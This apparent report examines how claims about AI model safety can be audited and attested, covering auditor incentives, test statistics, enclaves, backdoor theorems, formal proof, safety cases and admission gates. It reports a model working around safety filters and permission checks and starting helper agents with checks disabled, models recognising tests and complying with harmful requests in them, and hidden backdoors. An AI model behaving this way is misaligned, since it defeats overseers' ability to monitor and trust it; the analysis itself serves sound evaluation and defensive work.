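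Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often only days. Developers sometimes updated the model during testing, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the test questions. Google's enclave trial in November avoided this last problem but did not open all the software to inspection.

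An auditor with even limited access can tell the public something it could not find out for itself. METR, for example, read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers could not have judged this from the published version, and the developer's own assurance would have been weak evidence.

However, developers decide who gets access to their models. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may be refused access to the next one, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to soften their conclusions.

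### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how such pressure affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator certified the auditors, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

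The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. They assigned each treatment plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched these "back-checks" earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

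Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. For particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it. The back-checks found that 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%.

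The published figures also show how much a favorable report was worth as evidence.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The last row follows from the other two, assuming that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it. If they sometimes did, both of its percentages would be lower. A favorable report raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56% to 66% under the old system, and from 62% to 92% under the new one. Better auditors don't explain the difference, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system.

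Average emissions also fell. About six months after the last audits, they were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the comparison group. Part of that gap came from a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for them. More accurate reports changed behavior mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

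Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Applying it to AI

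In one respect, back-checks should work better for models than for factories. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker may get different readings. By contrast, if L signs M's digest with its result, a second laboratory can test exactly the same files with the same settings. If a repeat costs as much as the original, repeating one in five AAL-1 audits would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit, which a leading developer could easily afford.

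However, the second laboratory needs a number to compare, such as "0 of 3,000", and can't check the bare claim "safe to deploy". The Gujarat reforms worked on auditors who knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it. The same reforms would not help an AI auditor whose test misses the danger.

Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors to draw from. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited a few hundred plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, at a handful of organizations, some of which test for only one kind of danger. Each additional auditor who sees the weights could leak them, although running audits in protected hardware would reduce that risk. Gujarat's regulator also had power over the plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity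 of about one in ten. Frontier developers took part in outside evaluations mostly by choice, so one that disliked its assigned auditor could have refused to cooperate.

Brundage and colleagues propose many safeguards for independence. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and an oversight body could strip bad auditors of their accreditation. Lead auditors might also have to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. But Gujarat had certification, rotation and the threat of decertification, and these did not stop its auditors from giving false reports on a large scale. The regulator had come to consider the audits useless and barely reviewed them, so weak enforcement may be to blame rather than the payment system.

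The proposed levels only partly reflect this lesson, since only AAL-3 and above require the money to come from someone other than the developer. The paper calls for urgent research into alternatives, such as payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but doesn't choose among them. A central fund with random assignment has the best evidence behind it and doesn't require the deep access of AAL-3, so a regulator or an industry body could introduce it at AAL-1.

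### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of making independent audits a formality. Most of the accusations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. Some leading AI developers obtain SOC 2 reports, but the reports do not cover how a model behaves.

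*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for them, that audit firms approved these conclusions without real checks, and that Delve's software supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that some conclusions were written before the audit period ended.

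Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it issues no audit reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and alone give the final opinion. It describes the minutes as templates for customers to revise, and attributes similar wording across reports to the standard sets of controls its customers adopt. In a later statement, Delve repeated that it neither fakes evidence nor signs reports.

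In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, confirms that the leaked audit spreadsheet belonged to the company, but blames a cyberattack and a smear campaign that used fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Kaushik also concedes that Delve "fell short" of its own standards as it grew, and announces that it is removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits and halting any automation that touches audits. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers said they were moving to competitors. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company and its early backer Y Combinator had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. None of this proves fraud, and in April Villpress noted that no independent public investigation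 had fully verified the allegations.

Even by Delve's own account, customers could use an auditor from its network and received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested anything. A draft isn't necessarily improper, since a SOC 2 report includes the company's description of its own systems. But an audit firm that gets customers through Delve has a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness, as Gujarat's auditors did with the plants that hired them. If the central allegation is true, customers' business partners relied on reports from real audit firms that had checked very little. Digital signatures on those reports would have passed verification. The partners could have used them to identify the firm to blame, but only after somebody had leaked the evidence.

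### A verdict anyone can repeat

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes limiting an auditor's discretion by fixing the procedure so tightly that the same evidence always gives the same answer. The procedure is for companies that use AI and covers eight areas, including whether the company keeps a list of its AI systems, controls who can use them and responds to incidents. For each area, an independent "issuing partner" would compare the company's claims with its records and assign one of three levels: documented, operational or adversarial-ready. It would then register the verdict publicly, with a digest on a public ledger.

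The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, though Hillier calls it a standard. This version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027, and according to its opening notice, people should cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Hillier seeks "informational" status for it, so it would not be a standard even if the Task Force published it.

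The draft requires that the same claims and evidence, processed under the same version of the protocol, produce the same verdict:

```
verdict = f(claims, evidence, version)
```

This is a condition on *f* alone. A procedure that passed every company would satisfy it, and so would a sensible procedure given false records. Suppose D claims to run 12 AI systems and submits network logs that show 12, but it also runs a thirteenth, whose traffic an employee has deleted from the logs. The procedure compares 12 with 12 and returns a pass every time anyone runs it.

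The repetitions add no information, because the second verdict will match the first whether or not D's claim is true. Back-checks in Gujarat were informative because somebody returned to the plant and took a new reading. The equivalent here would be for the issuing partner to collect its own network data before D can edit it.

Repeatability protects against a biased issuer because an investigator who later obtained the evidence could rerun the procedure and show that the issuing partner had reported a better verdict than the evidence supported. But the investigator would also need the scoring method, which Hillier leaves outside the draft. The overall level is normally the lowest of the eight area levels, which stops a company from hiding one bad area behind seven good ones, but the draft allows exceptions where the parties have "otherwise asserted".

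The draft bars issuing partners from verifying AI systems they installed or operate, and lets them revoke a verdict if they discover falsified evidence. But the draft covers how a company manages its AI, and Hillier writes that it does not address whether the systems are correct or safe. D could honestly earn the highest level in all eight areas for a model that helps users build weapons.

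## The case that no attestation can establish safety

Suppose every safeguard described so far works. D registers its plan, an independent laboratory runs benchmark B in an enclave that D can't interfere with, and M complies with none of the 3,000 requests. The result is true and R has good reason to believe it. A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the result doesn't show M is safe to deploy. Better signing doesn't answer this objection, because the sceptic already accepts that the result is true.

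### What 3,000 refusals rule out

"Safe" covers every request M will ever receive, and B contains only a sample. Let *p* be the chance that M complies with a harmful request drawn from the same source as those in B. If the 3,000 requests are independent draws, the chance of a run with no failures is

```
(1 − p)^3000
```

M's chance of a clean run falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The chance is lower at any higher failure rate, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on *p*. For clean runs of other lengths, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of requests.

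If a service received 10 million requests like those in B every day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day. Most requests to a real service are harmless, though, and if only one in 1,000 of R's 10 million daily requests resembled those in B, the bound would allow ten harmful answers a day. M's true rate may be far below 0.1%, or even zero, but a laboratory would need about 30 million clean answers to lower the bound to one failure in 10 million.

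The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, but test sets often consist of variations on a few themes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test on influence operations with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations and these were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9%. If the ten conversations from a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 16 trials and the bound would be 17%.

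A perfect score on a finite test does not rule out failures, but published scores can hide this uncertainty. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a score of 84%, plus or minus 6 points, on long conversations about child safety through its programming interface, and 100% with no margin of error on claude.ai, its consumer service. The margin may be missing because the usual formula returns zero when every trial has the same outcome.

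A good score on one kind of request may not carry over to another. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk. In longer conversations on the same subject, with another model playing the user, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of cases (±14 points). The two tests use different grading, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but someone who saw only the first would have been far too optimistic about the second.

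The bound does not cover requests chosen by an adversary, because *p* is an average over requests like those in B and an attacker looks for the rare ones that M complies with. If M complies with only one phrasing in a million, the chance that 3,000 random requests include such a phrasing is 0.3%. An attacker who finds one by trial and error can reuse it and post it online, and M will then comply with nearly every request from people who copy it.

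Testers can search for such phrasings too. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The value of this negative result depends on how skilled the searchers were and how long they kept trying, and no formula turns their effort into an upper bound.

### One set of weights, several products

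A digest of M's weights doesn't identify the instructions, filters and tools that D or R adds to the model, or who uses it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they would have the same digest. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos. Their successors follow the same pattern, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

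Even within one product, the system prompt can make a large difference. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with the default prompt.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Programming interface, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate behavior in long conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |
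| Appropriate behavior in long conversations about self-harm | 60% | 94% |

On single harmful requests, the failure rate was about eleven times higher without the prompt. The prompt can also change which of two models looks safer. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers 96.34% of the time through the programming interface, more often than Fable 5.1, and 98.54% of the time on claude.ai, less often than Fable 5.1. An attestation that ranked the two models by their weights alone would be wrong for customers using either the programming interface or claude.ai, depending on which model it ranked first.

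Sometimes the answer comes from a model other than the weights with the attested score. When a safety filter blocks Fable 5.1, the service can pass the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic tested this arrangement and found that it made behavior slightly worse on several measures, because the replacement was less well aligned.

Tools and permissions matter more for models that act on a user's behalf. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Such behavior might do little damage in a chat window, but if a company gave the model access to its payment system and ran 10 million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean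 almost 1,000 incidents a day.

D could partly answer this objection by having an enclave attest to the whole configuration. But R changes that configuration whenever it connects another tool or gives the model wider permissions, and no digest covers the people who will use the model.

### Models that recognize a test

The 0.1% bound assumes that M responds to a request in B as it would to the same request from a real user. Recent models have a good deal of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

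*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. The project assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

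These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variance in models' ratings of real-use transcripts came from which model had written the transcript, when ideally none should.

Other measurements track how often models bring up being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates give only a minimum for how often models recognize tests, since a model may recognize one without mentioning it.

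Anthropic now also looks for unspoken awareness of being tested by translating a model's internal activity into text. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

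Recognizing a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. In flagged transcripts, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes internally treated the situation as a test and behaved well without mentioning it. In other cases, the model treated the environment as fake and complied with a harmful request. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which altering the internal signals associated with awareness changed safety-related behavior, which suggests that awareness has some effect.

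If model M recognizes test B, as some diesel cars once recognized an emissions test, the 0.1% bound applies only to M's behavior under test. An enclave would attest to the same result, 0 of 3,000, whether or not M recognized the test.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

If a model's behavior under test is unreliable evidence, an auditor might inspect its weights instead. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two theorems that limit what inspection can achieve when the person who trained the model wants to hide something. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input meets a secret condition.

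One theorem covers inspectors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It holds that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model in such a way that no inspector with realistic computing power can find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which D's attestation also assumes. So if signatures are secure enough for R to rely on, M could contain a backdoor that no benchmark will find.

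In the other theorem, the inspector has the architecture, the weights and the training data. For certain learning methods that rely on randomly chosen features, a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers can still plant a backdoor that the inspector can't detect. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including one related to lattices, the structures behind much post-quantum cryptography.

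Both theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the learning methods in the white-box theorem are much simpler than the ones that produce large language models. The theorems show that such backdoors are possible but provide no evidence that anyone has planted one. Attestation could help against the version that depends on tampered random numbers. If an enclave ran the training and drew its random numbers from a source D couldn't influence, D couldn't tamper with them.

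Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit in the other direction. When an attacker can affect a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, the attack works only if the training process can learn the secret condition from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples can then learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. This should reassure D about some attacks by its data suppliers, but it reassures R less about D, who can change the weights directly. An auditor would also first have to obtain inputs that trigger the backdoor.

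A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) gives methods that provably do this, but only for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has found such a pattern for the correct answers to open-ended requests.

Screening the training data instead of the finished model also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model.

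### Proofs that need no trusted signer

A mathematician might reply that R shouldn't rely on tests or signers at all, since some claims come with proofs that anyone can check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

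People who maintain and use Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, given the standard foundations of mathematics.

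None of the four grounds depends on who wrote the proof or whether that person was honest. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and used digests to confirm that different people were checking the same files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides scripts that anyone can use to repeat the checks. Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps to be proved in ordinary mathematical terms. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that the proof was correct before they could fully explain it.

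In the 1989 logic, a person who runs a checker can conclude X without assuming anything about D's sincerity or authority. Most people won't run one and will rely on testimony from those who did, but they can run the checker themselves whenever they like. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians especially value being able to work with people they have never met.

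*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an unknown source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only certain parts of memory. The program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys the policy, and a small checker on the owner's computer verifies the proof against the code before running it. The program doesn't need a signature, because if someone alters it on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

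Researchers have also proved some properties of neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified several properties of small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One such property is which advice a network gives when another aircraft approaches from a certain direction. Other work certifies that no change to an image below a given size will alter a classifier's answer. For language models, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

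These results cover every input in a defined set, including inputs an adversary might choose. D's 3,000 test requests can't do that, and a zero-knowledge proof of D's test covers only the 3,000 answers in one run. But each result requires a property that somebody can write down exactly.

### Stating what "safe" means

Proofs have become much easier to produce now that AI can write 17 million lines of one. For "M is safe to deploy", the greater difficulty is knowing what to prove. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months before anyone proved it. In ordinary notation, it is short:

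```
For every complex number s:
    if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, ...
    then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Every term here has an exact definition that mathematicians agree on. A similar statement about M might read:

```
For every request x, user u and set of tools t:
    harm( effects( M(x), u, t ) ) ≤ acceptable level
```

The weights and the arithmetic exactly define M(x), the model's output for input x. Defining the effects of that output would require a theory of what people do with answers, because the same list of chemical suppliers might help one user stock a school laboratory and another make a weapon.

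Experts disagree about what counts as "harm" even for a single answer. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to make an injection safer. The grading, which Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative, counts such operational detail as a failure, although many of these answers also discouraged drug use. A doctor who works with people who inject drugs might well call the same answer good practice. Setting the "acceptable level" means choosing who should bear which risks, and no proof can settle that choice.

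A research program called guaranteed safe AI addresses these problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but it needn't describe everything. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution.

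The resulting guarantee is only as good as the world model. Proof-carrying code needs a model of a processor, whose makers specify what each instruction does. A chatbot's world model must include its users, whose behavior has no such specification. If the model omits a way people can misuse an answer, the system can be unsafe even when the proof is valid, just as an enclave can correctly run a faulty grader.

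*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety can't be inferred from a world model's predictive accuracy alone, since errors in observation, memory, planning or action can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models people can analyze formally, and that detect and correct departures from the specification as they work. It cites early results, including learned models with measurable error, but the full combination is still a proposal.

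For now, R can probably get the most from formal proof by applying it to the software around M. Suppose R connects M to a payment tool and proves that the tool never transfers more than $100 without a human's approval. The proof would hold whatever M outputs, even if M contains a backdoor or behaves differently outside tests. M could still persuade an employee to approve a fraudulent transfer, so R would have to consider that risk separately.

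### Attestation inside a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Engineers rarely have a proof that a system is safe, and regulators don't accept a single test result in place of one.

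Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. Its discussion of misaligned models makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Four sub-claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training processes, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. The report then lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

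An attestation could support some of these claims. A signed record from an enclave could show that the alignment tests ran on the same weights the company uses, or that its monitoring software was running on a certain date. But no measurement of a computer could establish another of the eight claims, that "threat modeling is sufficient", because it means that Anthropic has thought of the dangers that matter.

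R could write a short safety case for a limited use of M, such as answering customers' questions about their bills. The table lists the premises the case might need.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The weights, prompt, filters and tools in service are the ones tested | Attestation by an enclave |
| M complied with 0 of 3,000 requests in B | Attestation by an enclave, or a zero-knowledge proof |
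| Harmful requests from R's customers will resemble those in B | R's own records, and tests with requests chosen by attackers |
| M behaves in service as it did under test | Monitoring in use, and experiments on evaluation awareness |
| M's tools can't cause serious harm even if M misbehaves | Analysis of permissions, and formal proof for some tools |
| R has considered the important dangers | Review by outside experts, and records of past incidents |

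Suppose R thinks each of the six premises is 95% likely to be true. R can't assume that they fail independently or all at once. In the worst case the chances of failure add up, so R can conclude only that all six are true with a probability of at least 70%. If attestation makes the first two practically certain, this lower bound rises to 80%. Raising it further requires better evidence for the other four premises, not more attestation.

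A safety case also gives R a place to record what has changed. In September 2026 Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because reports of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A signed test result remains valid after such a revision. If R knows which premises the incidents weakened, it can check whether its own use of the model still depends on them.

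## What an admission gate can and cannot establish

R could refuse to run any model that arrives without valid attestations. People who favor signed claims for accountability would expect a lot from this rule, because a developer who wants R's business would have to sign something specific. A sceptic would say that the rule keeps out badly documented models but can still admit a dangerous model whose documents are excellent.

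Signatures do little good if nobody checks them. GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, the documentation for its tool that signs records of how software was built, states that generating attestations brings no security benefit until someone verifies them. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, measured how often AI coding assistants do this. Shan made nine copies of each of six research-software projects. Some copies had valid signatures or build records, some had signatures from the wrong issuer, and one had none. Three models installed the copies in 1,920 trials. The assistant opened a signature or similar record before installing in nine trials, and it never ran a verification command. Requiring approval for each command didn't change this, and neither did using more capable models in a smaller set of extra trials. The trials covered ordinary software packages,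 but there is no obvious reason to expect an assistant to be more careful when installing a language model. Shan concludes that verification has to be built into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens whether or not the model initiates it.

### A decision in seven steps

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) is a four-page position paper that proposes a gate to check every model, dataset and software package before it enters an environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The paper includes a plan for evaluating the gate but no results.

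Working tools already cover parts of the design. Both of the tools described below run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, which starts programs in units called pods. Sigstore's model validation operator checks signed model files before a pod can use them. Kyverno applies written rules to whatever someone tries to start, including rules about the signatures on container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A complete gate for M would work like this:

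1. *Find the digest.* People usually request a model by a name or tag, such as "model-M:latest", and the publisher can later point the same tag at different files. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* can replace an image's tag with its digest, so that the check and the running system refer to the same bytes.
2. *Verify the signatures.* The gate hashes the files, compares them with the signed manifest and checks that every other attestation refers to the same model.
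3. *Match the signer against a list.* Anyone can make a valid signature with their own key, so the gate needs to know whose signatures count. Sigstore's operator requires the exact identity and login provider. Kyverno also accepts patterns, and one example in its documentation covers every workflow file in a repository. Under that rule, anyone who can add a workflow there can produce an acceptable signature.
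4. *Compare the claims with the policy.* Kyverno can open an attestation and test a field. Its documentation tests whether a software parts list is in the right format, and a rule about benchmark scores could work the same way.
5. *Scan the files.* Some formats for storing weights, including Python's pickle, can run a program as the file loads. The gate rejects such formats and searches the package for malicious code.
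6. *Allow, quarantine or block.* Tan and colleagues use quarantine when the evidence is insufficient. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code. The gate holds it and lists what the team must supply. If the team also loads the model in a sandbox and sees it trying to open network connections, the gate blocks it.
7. *Record the decision*, with the reasons.

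Tan and colleagues also restrict what an admitted model can do, for example by limiting its network access and the files it can read. Those limits don't depend on a signature, and they still apply if the gate has admitted a model it should have rejected.

According to *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, Sigstore's operator watches for pods with a particular label and adds a small program that verifies the model before the main application runs. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start. A pod without the label starts unchecked. In *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a conference talk, Ayushi and Sharma (2026) close this gap by adding Kyverno rules that block workloads with unsigned models. The operator is at an early stage. Sigstore's announcement described it as alpha software, and Red Hat released its own version in March 2026 as a "Technology Preview" (*RHSA-2026:4276*, 2026), a category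 that Red Hat advises customers not to use in production (*Technology previews*).

### Five bundles, one policy

Suppose R writes this policy for models that will answer its customers:

```
Policy 4
1. D's release workflow signed a manifest,
   and every file matches it.                        otherwise block
2. D's test team signed a result for benchmark B,
   on the same digest, within the last 90 days.      otherwise quarantine
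3. The result shows 3 or fewer compliant answers
   out of 3,000.                                     otherwise block
4. The weights are in a format that can't run code,
   and the scanner finds nothing malicious.          otherwise block
```

Five bundles then arrive, each containing a model named M and its attestations. In the first, an attacker has changed some of the weights since D signed them. In the second, a stranger has fine-tuned M and signed both the new files and a test result with a personal account. The third, from D, has genuine files but no result for B. The fourth has a result of 0 of 3,000, although M complied with nine requests and D knows it. In the fifth, the score of 0 is true, but M will help a user break into computers if asked in a long series of innocent-looking steps, which B doesn't test.

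| Bundle | Files match the manifest | Signer is on the list | Result for B | Scan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | No | Yes | 0 of 3,000 | Clean | Block |
| Unknown signer | Yes | No | 0 of 3,000 | Clean | Block |
| Missing test | Yes | Yes | None | Clean | Quarantine |
| False score | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3,000 | Clean | Allow |
| True score, unsafe model | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3,000 | Clean | Allow |

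The last two rows are the same in every column. A safe model whose score was reported honestly would produce that row too. Since the gate uses only these columns, it has to treat all three models alike. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the reported score is 0 for all three.

R can catch the false score by demanding different evidence. If rule 2 required a result signed by an enclave that ran the whole test, D couldn't produce a 0 for this model, and the bundle would go into quarantine for lack of a valid result. R could also have the gate rerun a random sample of the requests, which might reveal one of the nine failures. A gate can enforce remedies that other people propose, such as enclaves and independent laboratories, but only if someone writes them into the policy.

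None of this would stop the unsafe model, because its score is true. R would need a test for the dangerous ability, or limits on what M can reach. Tan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for backdoors, which they say static scanning can't fully detect. Their planned evaluation may overstate how well the gate handles backdoors. It measures coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, so a backdoored model quarantined for lacking a signature would count as covered, even though the same model might pass with the right paperwork.

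### How much refusal gains

The gain from a gate depends on where bad models come from. Suppose R is offered 1,000 models, of which attackers have altered 20 and another 50 are unsafe as their developers made them. Without a gate, 7% of the models R installs are bad. If the gate stops all 20 altered models and nothing else, 50 of the remaining 980 are bad, or 5.1%. If attackers had instead altered 50 and only 20 were unsafe as made, the share would fall to 2.1%. A company that downloads models from public hubs, where anyone can upload a file, therefore has more to gain from a gate than one that gets a single model directly from a developer it knows.

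Refusing models with missing tests is harder to judge. If developers are careful about what they sign, a missing signature is a bad sign. On the earlier figures, it lowers R's confidence in a claim from 70% to 11%, so quarantine is a sensible response. If developers would sign anything, a missing result is no evidence about the model, and R turns away good models as often as bad ones. A developer willing to lie will also find it easy to supply the missing document. A gate therefore adds the most where signers already have a reason to be honest. It may also make dishonesty more tempting, because it raises *G*, D's gain from a false score in the earlier inequality. R then has to raise the chance of detection or the penalty to match.

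### What a pass establishes

When R's gate admits M, the gate has established four things, assuming the cryptography is sound and the gate's software works. The files had particular digests when the gate hashed them. Keys linked to listed identities signed the manifest and the result. The result contained particular values. Those values met version 4 of R's policy at the time of the decision.

Everything else depends on somebody's word or judgment. The gate does not check whether the login provider identified the signers correctly, whether anyone had hijacked their accounts, whether D's numbers are true, or whether the scanner would recognize malicious code. Nor does it check whether the policy's author chose a relevant benchmark and a sensible threshold. Anyone who can edit the policy or the list of signers can get any model admitted.

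GitHub warns that "artifact attestations are not a guarantee that an artifact is secure". It explains that they link software to the source code and instructions used to build it, and leaves users to set their own criteria, evaluate the content and decide what risk to accept. Even a perfect link of this kind would not let anyone read a language model's weights.

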